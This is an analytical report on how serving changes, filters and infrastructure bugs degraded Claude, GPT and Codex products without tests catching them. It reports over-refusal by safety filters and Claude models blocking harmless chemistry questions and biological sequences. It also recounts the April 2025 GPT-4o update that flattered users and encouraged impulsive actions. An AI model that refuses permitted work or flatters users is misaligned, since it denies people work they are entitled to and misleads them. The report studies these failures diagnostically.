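Three of the min-p authors also worked on the agent experiments by Roush and colleagues, where min-p did far better than top-p at temperature 1.5. That result is compatible with the one from Schaeffer and colleagues, who compared the best score each sampler could reach, because the best scores usually come at moderate temperatures. La Rosa's tests support this reading. Among models that kept their accuracy, no cut-off rule beat plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0, and the cut-offs helped only once higher temperatures had begun to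 damage the output. For an operator who stays near the defaults, switching to min-p probably makes little difference to ratings or correctness.

### Instructions to be brief

Output tokens cost money and take time to generate, so operators often ask for short answers, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. A model that doesn't reason separately can write out intermediate steps only in its visible answer. In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A model that writes "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" can use the 9 when it multiplies, while one that may write only the answer has to do the whole calculation before its first token.

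*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) measured the effect by changing only the system prompt. One version asked for full sentences with step-by-step reasoning. Others asked for telegraphic text without articles or prepositions, for keywords only, or for at most 15 tokens in total. The last column covers BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Model | GSM8K, full sentences | Telegraphic | Keywords | 15 tokens | BoolQ, full sentences and 15 tokens |
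|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 95.6 | 93.4 | 57.5 | 87.6, 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 96.7 | 69.2 | 90.1, 90.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 90.8 | 12.7 | 85.7, 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 38.5 | 89.7, 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.4 | 72.3 | 46.9 | 23.8 | 79.4, 85.0 |

Telegraphic answers did not clearly lower the scores of the four commercial models, and they cost 1.4 to 2.4 times less on three of them. The small Qwen model's score fell by ten points. When answers were limited to 15 tokens, every model got much worse at arithmetic and slightly better at yes-or-no questions. An operator who tested short answers only on yes-or-no questions would therefore conclude that they did no harm.

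Adeyemi and colleagues collected no human ratings. Across six models, they found that 51.9% of the telegraphic answers were correct but, according to a model that checks whether one text follows from another, no longer matched the meaning of the full version. Often the explanation was missing. Since voters on public arenas tend to prefer longer answers, a brevity instruction might well fail a preference test even if it left correctness intact. Raters would then be blocking a change that did no harm to the work, which is the opposite of the usual error.

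### Hidden reasoning

Many newer models do their working in a separate text that users don't see, so a short visible answer need not mean less reasoning. GPT-5.4 showed about 56 tokens per BoolQ answer but billed for about 198. It also kept the highest arithmetic score under the 15-token instruction, although it still lost 28 points. (The paper calls this model GPT-5.4, but the version identifier it lists belongs to GPT-5 from August 2025.)

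The protection disappears if a length limit counts the hidden text. When a small DeepSeek reasoning model had a limit of 20 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined, its arithmetic score fell from 51.3% to 0.3%. Kimi K2.6 used all its tokens on reasoning and returned an empty answer to at least 99% of questions, even under the telegraphic instruction with its limit of 300 tokens. Users would notice a blank reply at once, but they would find it harder to notice a limit that cuts the reasoning short and still leaves room for a confident answer.

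### Shortened inputs and required formats

An operator may also try to save money by shortening what the model reads. When Adeyemi and colleagues removed articles, prepositions and similar words from the questions, GPT-4o's GSM8K score fell from 89.8% to 74.4%. Most commercial models also wrote longer answers, so the shortening didn't save money on them. LLMLingua-2, a program that learns which words to drop, did even worse at its default setting. It deleted the letters that label multiple-choice options, and accuracy on an easy science test fell to 6–7%. Its designers intended it for long documents and worked examples, but an operator could easily misuse it in the same way.

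Formats cause a different problem, because the software that reads an answer may reject one that is otherwise right. The agent harness that Roush and colleagues used requires one action per turn. OLMo 3.1 32B kept sending several, so the harness ended 95% of its attempts and the model repaired nothing. That score is weak evidence of how well the model can program.

Format problems can also make a new version look better than it is. Gemma 4 E4B appeared to gain 35 points on science questions when it answered in telegraphic style, but the scoring program could find an answer in only 49% of its full-sentence responses, compared with 88% of its telegraphic ones. An operator who tests a new prompt needs to count unreadable answers separately to avoid mistaking a change in format for a change in ability.

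None of these format tests included human raters. The best evidence on a system-prompt instruction that people did judge is still Hosking and colleagues' experiment with assertive and cautious answers.

### Harmless requests that filters block

A safety filter may block a harmless request or send it to a weaker model. Developers also train models to refuse, but any loss of reasoning ability from that training comes from the new weights, not from a deployment-time change.

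The false alarm rate depends heavily on who is asking. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its filters blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam set, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Neither set contains requests for weapons. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms for the same level of protection, so the researchers attribute the problem to the classifiers' limited ability. Anthropic later reduced Fable 5's biology fallbacks as well, but a biologist can't work out from a percentage cut how many harmless questions the filter still flags.

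If a model answers 80% of hard chemistry questions correctly and a filter blocks 26% of them at random, the score falls to 59%. If the filter instead sends those questions to a second model that gets 60% right, the score falls only to 75%.

Neither loss would show up in ordinary preference data. If such questions make up 0.5% of traffic, the filter damages about 0.13% of conversations, and a preference test would need about 3.6 million votes to detect the loss, even if raters noticed every refusal. With triggered analysis, a few dozen ratings should be plenty to detect outright refusals. Rerouting is harder to detect this way because the rater sees a normal-looking answer that may contain mistakes.

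Test scores can also hide refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models screened biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Haiku 4.5 refused none. The figures don't show how many refusals came from a filter and how many from the model's training. An evaluator who excludes refusals scores each model only on the sequences it did not refuse. In this study, counting refusals as hazard warnings instead of excluding them changed the measured detection rate by an order of magnitude. A capability evaluation should count refusals of harmless requests as failures, because the user's task was not completed.

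### Rerouted coding requests in February 2026

On February 5, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced stronger safeguards for all users of GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable model for cybersecurity. A week later, a paying user wrote in the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that the coding agent had suddenly become much slower and felt very different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering.

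*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post from April, describes the same arrangement as a deliberate safeguard. According to the post, a classifier monitors the conversation and reroutes risky-looking requests to GPT-5.2, and the user sees a notice. The February user described the switch as silent, so the notice may have been added later or been easy to miss. Other users at the time blamed a bug that had mistakenly flagged accounts. The log is good evidence that at least one person was rerouted, but neither source shows how many harmless requests were affected.

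Customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface may get an error instead of a substitute answer. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it may temporarily block suspicious traffic from the models and return an error code. A customer's software can count these errors much more easily than substitute answers.

The February case has only one of the three parts of the full pattern on record, the serving change. Nobody published a preference test or compared the two models' success on the rerouted work. But the user noticed the change during an afternoon of ordinary work, before looking at any log.

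## Company reports of changes that passed testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written two accounts of products that got worse without setting off the company's usual checks. The companies can see every release, test result and complaint, but they wrote these accounts after users complained, and they chose which figures to include. They had little reason to write about changes that their tests stopped or regressions that nobody noticed, so the four incidents can't show how often testing fails.

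### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that had done well in an A/B test, and withdrew it within days. The update was a retrained model that flattered users, so it shows how a preference test can fail, but it is not an example of a serving change that reduced capability.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. The new model was too agreeable. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback for two days and by Sunday had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the first users had the faulty model for up to five days.

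The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

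OpenAI then ran an A/B test of the model that also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn it in a test, so the ratings were not an independent check on the training. In terms of the earlier win-rate formula, OpenAI had raised *s*, the share of conversations that the new version wins on style, and then used a test that rewards a high *s*.

Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good, so OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' vague unease.

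OpenAI later wrote that the testers had noticed a problem its other tests missed. It hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so this one case doesn't establish how much weight such warnings deserve. OpenAI also didn't report the size of the A/B test or the win rate, or explain why test users liked a model that drew objections within two days of its launch. Perhaps people enjoy a flattering answer once but grow suspicious when the praise continues, or when they see the same praise for somebody else's bad idea, in which case ratings of single answers would record only the first reaction.

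### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs, all in serving, that had intermittently made Claude's answers worse. By late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were widely sharing examples of weak code and contradictory answers, and some suspected that Anthropic was throttling its models or had quietly changed them. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

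The dates below come from the postmortem, from Anthropic's public incident page *Model output quality* (2025), and from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Models | Dates | Published extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | 16% of requests in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 | None |
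| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | None |
| Faulty top-k operation | Haiku 3.5, some Sonnet 4 | August 26 to September 5 | None |
| Faulty top-k operation | Opus 3 | Until September 12 | None |

At first, the routing fault sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for conversations of up to a million tokens. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its machines, and two days later the share peaked at 16%. Kellogg (2025) points out in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. One programmer could therefore get poor answers repeatedly while a colleague saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic didn't explain why these servers did worse on ordinary requests, but Kellogg presumes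 that they ran a model with somewhat different training.

A preference test would have had little chance of catching the problem early, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. If every misrouted answer was worse and raters noticed half of them, a test would have needed about 386,000 votes to reach 80% power. At 16%, about 970 votes would have been enough. But operators normally run preference tests before releasing a new version, and here the damage grew because of a traffic adjustment, which few people would consider a new version.

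The second bug was a misconfiguration of Anthropic's TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2, eight days after making it.

### How the top-k bug removed the best word

Educative's *What went wrong with Claude?* explains that in the third case, the model's probabilities were correct but the software that chose from them was faulty.

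Before sampling a token, the software lists the most likely candidates. Sorting every token takes time because a real vocabulary is large and Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips, so it used a faster, approximate version of top-k. A common method of this kind divides the tokens into groups, keeps the most likely token in each group and sorts only those. In the earlier toy vocabulary, if *passed* (64%) shares a group with *failed* (20%), and *ran* (14%) shares one with *sang* (2%), the method keeps *passed* and *ran* but drops *failed*, the second most likely token. With many groups, such losses are rare and mostly affect unlikely words. The most likely token overall is always kept, because it is also the most likely in its group.

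In August 2025, Claude's top token sometimes disappeared anyway. The postmortem traces the fault through several steps:

1. The models computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU's processors work natively with 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that turns the code into instructions for the chip, kept the extra precision in some operations and dropped it in others. Two operations could then disagree about which token was the most likely, and the software could lose that token. As a simplified illustration, the probability of *passed* is 0.6370, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.6367. An operation that looked for a token with a probability of at least 0.6370 would reject it.
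2. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software occasionally dropped tokens at temperature zero, and it added a workaround.
3. On August 26, 2025, it released a rewrite of the sampling code. Its engineers believed that they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the approximate top-k operation returned completely wrong results. Without the workaround, those results reached users.

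If *passed* disappears from the toy example, the remaining probabilities rescale to 56% for *failed*, 39% for *ran* and 5% for *sang*. In ordinary prose, losing the top choice often matters little because the second choice is a synonym. But if the model gives a closing bracket a 99.9% probability, losing that token leaves only tokens that break the program.

The bug was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result could depend on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, or on whether engineers had debugging tools turned on. Roune, who led software for one generation of Google's TPUs, calls this an intermittent correctness bug and considers it the worst kind. The system shows no error message, and much of the time it gives the right output.

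### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not detect the problem. The company says this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a stray token breaks a line of code, the model may fix the error, and a benchmark then counts the task as solved. A user would still have seen the model waste time on a mistake it would not normally make.

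The share of affected requests was also small at first. Suppose an evaluation sends 1,000 tasks, one request each, through a router that misdirects 0.8% of them. About eight tasks go to the wrong server, and if half of those fail as a result, the score falls by 0.4 points. That is less than the standard error, which is about 1.3 points for a model that solves 80% of the tasks. An evaluation that connects directly to correctly configured servers would miss the routing fault. Anthropic later promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that it had not been doing so.

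Engineers had trouble investigating complaints too. Anthropic's privacy controls limit their access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the change in load balancing. Anthropic says on its incident page that detailed reports from users helped it isolate the bugs.

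Some engineers thought Anthropic had relied on the wrong kind of test. Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, noted that there seemed to be no unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a single piece of code. The test Anthropic published for the compiler bug only printed the outputs, and the company's plans relied mostly on more evaluations of the whole model. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* makes a similar argument. A top-k operation must not leave out any value larger than one it returns, and even an approximate version should return the largest value. A test of this property checks the numbers directly, so its result doesn't depend on how well the model recovers from a bad token.

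Such a test still has to hit the conditions that trigger the bug. With random inputs, a fault that appears in one in a million cases takes about a million tries to find. Theorem Labs describes a method that requires work proportional only to the logarithm of a bug's rarity. It developed the demonstration after the bug was public, but did not use the code that reproduces the bug. Roune considers XLA's test suite the most thorough of any AI compiler's and suspects that approximate top-k received too little testing because it was new. If he is right about the rest of the suite, a company with weaker tests should expect more faults of this kind.

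Anthropic confirmed that its users were right but never published how far accuracy had fallen. On September 9, it vaguely reported on its incident page that a bug affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a greater impact from August 29. It gave the 16% figure eight days later in its postmortem. Kellogg appreciated the detail but thought it was minimal transparency and that Anthropic owed users more.

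### Codex, October 2025

Around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for its coding agent Codex, more users began to complain that Codex was performing worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the Codex team saw no immediate evidence of this in its own work or top-line product metrics. The team still assigned a group of engineers to spend a full week looking for causes.

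The team first improved the command that users run to send feedback, so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same set-up as outside customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn pieces of code on or off for some users.

OpenAI's engineers found no single large fault that explained a steady decline, but they did find several smaller ones, including one involving hardware. They modeled statistically how hourly user retention varied with factors such as hardware, program version, operating system and time of day, and they ran evaluations on each type of machine. The evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, and the retention data gave this some support, so OpenAI removed those machines. The usage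 data had contained signs of the problem, but averaging over all users hid them.

A second problem was compaction. When a conversation nearly reaches the maximum length the model can read, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the history and continues from the summary. Users complained about this early on, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Codex had also been summarising earlier summaries. If each summary kept 90% of the important details, five in a row would keep only 59%. A growing share of sessions used compaction, so the average quality of Codex's work could fall even when OpenAI changed nothing.

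The third was a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that makes a model's output follow a set format by restricting which tokens it can choose. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. In one example, an explanation of C# code began in English and ended in Korean. OpenAI believes this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Any rater would notice such an answer, but at that rate a preference test would need almost a million votes to detect the bug reliably.

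OpenAI did not confirm other suspicions. Users said that tasks took much longer, but OpenAI's measurements showed improved response times. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying commands with longer and longer time limits. The team also found that its software had begun adding two extra line breaks to each request, but concluded that they were harmless. Evaluations of two months of prompt changes showed no regression.

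Part of the decline may have come from users connecting more external tools to Codex over time, as OpenAI's evaluations favoured simpler set-ups. Tibo doesn't say how large the losses from older hardware or compaction were, so it is unclear how much of the dissatisfaction any of these causes explains. By October 31, about six weeks after the launch of GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI had removed the older machines and improved compaction, and it expected to fix the sampling bug within days.

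### A Codex fault that the inquiry missed

The inquiry overlooked at least one serious fault, which shipped on October 1, 2025, in version 0.43.0 of the Codex command-line program. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, describes the fault.

When Codex tests code, it starts other programs on the user's computer. Some of these rely on settings such as LD_LIBRARY_PATH, which lists folders of shared software libraries. The October release deleted these settings as Codex started up, before most of its logging began. This made no difference on many computers, but on others, programs could no longer find their fast mathematics or graphics-chip libraries and switched to slower ones, often without an error message. Users who checked the settings in their own terminal saw nothing wrong, because the settings were missing only inside Codex.

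In johnzfitch's benchmark, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it, or about 11 times as long. The developer also reports that some work on graphics chips ran 100 to 300 times slower. In its release notes, OpenAI confirms the cause, puts the slowdown at more than tenfold and thanks johnzfitch for the investigation. According to the note attached to OpenAI's fix, engineers had added the deletion as a sensible security precaution, not in response to a known threat.

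johnzfitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. The October inquiry had run evaluations on every version of the program from 0.40 onward. It therefore tested the release that introduced the fault, and it still found no loss of performance. The likeliest explanation is that OpenAI's test machines didn't depend on the deleted settings. Even a large set of coding tasks can miss a fault like this if every task runs on the same kind of computer.

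Neither OpenAI nor johnzfitch measured how many tasks failed because of the fault. A slow library still gives the right answer, but it can make a job run past its time limit and fail, and johnzfitch lists timeouts among the symptoms. The fault may have caused some of the long waits that users reported in October, though nobody has established a link.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Users of Claude Code began complaining about its quality in early March 2026. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes.

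| Change | Active in 2026 | Results of tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| Clearing of old reasoning, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | No fault found |
| Brevity instruction | April 16 to 20 | No regression over several weeks |

None of these changes altered the model's weights or the programming interface that other companies use, so an evaluation of the bare model through that interface would not have revealed a problem.

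Anthropic made the first change after some users complained that Opus 4.6, released in February, thought for too long at high effort and used too many tokens. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic knew about the loss and decided the speed was worth it.

People soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. In response, Anthropic added a start-up notice and a selector to make the effort setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. An A/B test that counted how many people switched back would have recorded this as approval, even though people often leave a default alone whether or not they like it. The complaints may also have come from a minority with difficult work. Anthropic doesn't say how many users were in either group. It restored high effort after 34 days, when more customers said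 they wanted the more intelligent setting as the default and would choose less effort for simple tasks. Everyone notices a long wait, but a slightly weaker answer may not cause trouble until later, so early feedback can easily favour the faster setting.

### The bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning

The second change was meant to help people who returned to an old session. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. A user comes back after an hour to a session with 900,000 tokens of history, and the first message alone uses up a large part of the user's allowance because the stored results have expired. Anthropic planned to clear the old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then let new reasoning build up as usual.

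Instead of clearing Claude's earlier reasoning once, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. A message sent while Claude was using a tool also started a new turn, so the model could lose its reasoning about its current task. An agent repairing the date function could still see that it had changed the rule for the year 1900, but not why, and might change it back. Users described forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The constant clearing also stopped the program from reusing stored results. Anthropic believes this is why some people's usage limits ran out faster than expected, which was the opposite of what the change was meant to do.

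The faulty code had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and most automatic tests run without pausing. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

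Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it released a fix 15 days after the change. It later asked two of its models to review the original code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### The brevity instruction

The third change comes closest to a serving change with a measured loss in capability. Anthropic knew that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems, but the wordiness also increased token use. Anthropic added the length limits to the system prompt, saw no regressions in several weeks of internal testing, and released them with the model on April 16.

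While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using more evaluations than it had run before the release. On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did 3% worse with the instruction in place. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20, four days after releasing it.

The 3% drop could be due to chance. It comes from one evaluation in a set of unknown size, and the more evaluations a company runs, the more likely it is that one of them falls by chance. A drop in both models is harder to attribute to chance, though. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give a margin of error or say whether 3% means percentage points. It says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the instruction might have done less harm on its own.

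The result is compatible with Adeyemi and colleagues' finding that telegraphic answers did not clearly hurt commercial models at arithmetic. Claude Code's instruction also limited the text the model could write between tool calls, which may help it keep track of its work during a long repair.

### What users disputed

No preference test is on record for any of the three Claude Code changes. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not easily tell them from the normal variation in user feedback. It says the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

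Stella Laurenzo, one of those who published evidence, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, Laurenzo found that Claude Code had stopped studying code before editing it and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes that Anthropic identified, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's findings.

Other users doubted that the account was complete. One commenter suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to cut its own costs and that shorter waits were only an excuse. Some users reported that Claude Code was handing parts of their tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. Users could see when this happened only in a detailed log, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention these handoffs. Another user found the brevity instruction still in the system prompt after Anthropic had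 announced its removal, and wrote a program to counteract it. That user's impression of better output is weak evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, though InfoQ treats the workaround's success as support for it.

The dates provide a better check, because none of the three changes was active between the fix on April 10 and the new instruction on April 16. If the changes fully explain the decline, Claude Code should have worked normally that week for anyone who had installed the fix.

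### Parts of the pattern on record

No incident has a serving change, a passed preference test and a measured capability regression all on record. Only the GPT-4o update has a documented preference test, and only the brevity instruction has a published figure for the loss in quality.

| Case | Serving change | Passed preference test | Measured drop in correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No, a retrained model | Yes, but without published figures | No, the harm was flattery |
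| Claude: misrouting, corrupted output and top-k | Yes | None reported | No, only the share of misrouted requests |
| Codex: older hardware and compaction | Yes | None reported | Yes, but of unpublished size |
| Codex: constrained sampling | Yes | None reported | No, only the share of sessions |
| Codex: deleted settings | Yes | None reported | No, only the slowdown |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | Yes | None reported | Yes, "slightly lower intelligence" |
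| Claude Code: erased reasoning | Yes | None reported | No |
| Claude Code: brevity instruction | Yes | None reported | Yes, 3% on one evaluation |

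## Evidence from outside: user complaints, trackers and provider comparisons

Users suspected several of these faults before the companies confirmed them. People outside a company can't inspect its servers, but they can compare experiences, run the same tasks every day, send one prompt to several hosts and read the settings that a product downloads to their computers. All of these methods can produce false alarms, each for a different reason.

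### Complaints that came first

In late August 2025 Anthropic confirmed that for 56.5 hours Claude Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests. Willison (2025) found this notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. In April 2026, after Anthropic explained the faults in Claude Code, Willison (2026) wrote that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

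One of the most detailed of those complaints was an analysis of session files by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to the blog Rentier Digital, Laurenzo filed it on April 2, 21 days before Anthropic published its explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier said it announced two changes to the product in its public changelog. In reply to a detailed user analysis, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that a February update hid the model's thinking from the display without reducing it. Shorter visible reasoning was therefore weak evidence that the model was thinking less, though other faults were real.

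OpenAI had a similar case a month later. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that on May 15, 2026, the head of Codex acknowledged that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours.

But users also complain about releases in which nobody finds a fault. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a 'step backwards' by disappointed early users*, people were calling GPT-5.2 a step backwards and "too corporate" within 24 hours of its launch. Those complaints may be fair about its tone, but they are weak evidence about whether the model solves fewer problems. The developer of a consumer product built on language models wrote in January 2026 that heavy users always report a decline, even when every available statistic shows none. Several times the developer had announced an improvement before it went live, and users immediately wrote in to praise it.

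A surge of complaints is weak evidence of a fault if sound releases provoke one nearly as often as faulty ones. Suppose one release in five has a fault, and complaints surge after 95% of the faulty releases and 70% of the sound ones. A surge then raises the probability of a fault only from 20% to about 25%. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

Some complaints are much stronger evidence than others. Rising expectations can't easily explain Thai characters in an English answer, or a log showing a different model from the one the user selected. Johnzfitch's report on Codex included a calculation that anyone could time with and without the fault. Engineers have much less to check when a user reports only a general feeling that the model has become lazy.

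### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reports that praise for GPT-6 Astra gave way within days of its release to complaints that it had become less intelligent. According to the Chinese technology site, Chinese-speaking users were affected most, OpenAI had routed many of them to weaker models, and users elsewhere had trouble connecting. The article attributes the problems to a shortage of computing power, but it relies on forum posts and gives no data on OpenAI's servers.

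Its headline says that OpenAI has started to fix the problem, but the article quotes no statement from the company. The article reports that some users said a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex software, released on September 15, had helped a little. Users who expect a fix may notice an improvement whether or not there is one, as the consumer developer's experience suggests.

The article recommends a web page meant to identify the model behind an answer. The page supplies three random challenges, and the user pastes in the model's replies. The page then compares them with the patterns typical of different models' supposedly random numbers. A reliable test could show that OpenAI had substituted another model. But the article gives no error rate, and a new system prompt or temperature might also change the numbers. If 10,000 people tested the genuine model and the page wrongly flagged 5%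 of the tests, 500 people could post false results.

Several causes could explain the complaints. A router might misclassify the difficulty of Chinese prompts, or a safety filter might reroute harmless requests, as apparently happened with Codex in February. Some users may have expected more after the early praise. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to send the same difficult tasks from different regions in the same hour, score the answers and record which model produced each one. No such measurement is on record, so the claim that Astra got worse remains unconfirmed.

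### Changed format or lost ability

An earlier dispute shows that measurements can mislead too. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The first version of the paper also reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

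Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had confused behaviour with capability. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which help a chat window display the code properly but stop a program from running if nobody removes them. With the marks removed, 70% of the June version's programs passed, compared with 52% of the March version's, so the code had apparently improved.

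The prime-number test had a different flaw: every number in it was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero, although neither can tell primes from composites. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with equal numbers of each. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. They attributed the drop partly to the June version being less responsive to instructions to reason step by step.

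The critics were therefore right about the code, but part of the mathematical decline remained after the correction. OpenAI had released the two versions as separate models, so the study is not evidence about serving changes. However, the formatting problem it found could easily recur after a serving change. In June 2023 that problem would have caused failures in software that ran the code automatically, but users who copied the code from a chat window would not have noticed it.

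### Daily trackers

After Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, an independent group called MarginLab began testing Claude Code every day. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, it uses a selection of tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software problems with automatic checks. MarginLab runs the latest version of Claude Code directly, without a harness of its own, so its scores can reflect changes to the program's prompts and tools as well as to the model.

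The tracker runs 50 tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the smallest changes in pass rate that MarginLab counts as significant at the 5% level. The last column below is calculated from those thresholds, assuming the normal pass rate is known exactly.

| Period | Tasks | Change needed, in points | Drop it would catch 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 | About 20 |
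| One week | 350 | 4.8 | About 7 |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 | About 3.3 |

A single day's result can reveal only a very large failure. Daily tests will also produce false alarms, because a two-sided test at the 5% level shows a significant drop on about 2.5% of days when nothing has changed, or about nine days a year.

In late January 2026 the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, responded that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on January 26 and reversed it on January 28. This is the clearest case of a company confirming a problem after a public tracker showed a decline. But if the 4% means percentage points, a fault lasting two or three days could account for the whole monthly drop only if it lowered the pass rate by 40 to 60 points on those days, and the tracker's usual pass rate was not much higher than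 that. The fault may explain part of the drop, and the rest could be chance or something that Anthropic didn't identify.

A co-author of the original SWE-bench suggested running 300 tasks five to ten times a day. Five runs would give 1,500 results, enough to lower the daily threshold to about 2.5 points. MarginLab estimated that its 50 daily tasks would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so 1,500 would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day. A large AI company could afford this much more easily than a volunteer project could.

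Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't help if none of them trigger the fault. While users were discussing a detailed report that Opus 4.6's work was getting worse, one of them checked the tracker, and it showed "Nominal". A benchmark that runs without long pauses could not have triggered the bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning, so the users noticed a real problem that the tracker apparently did not detect.

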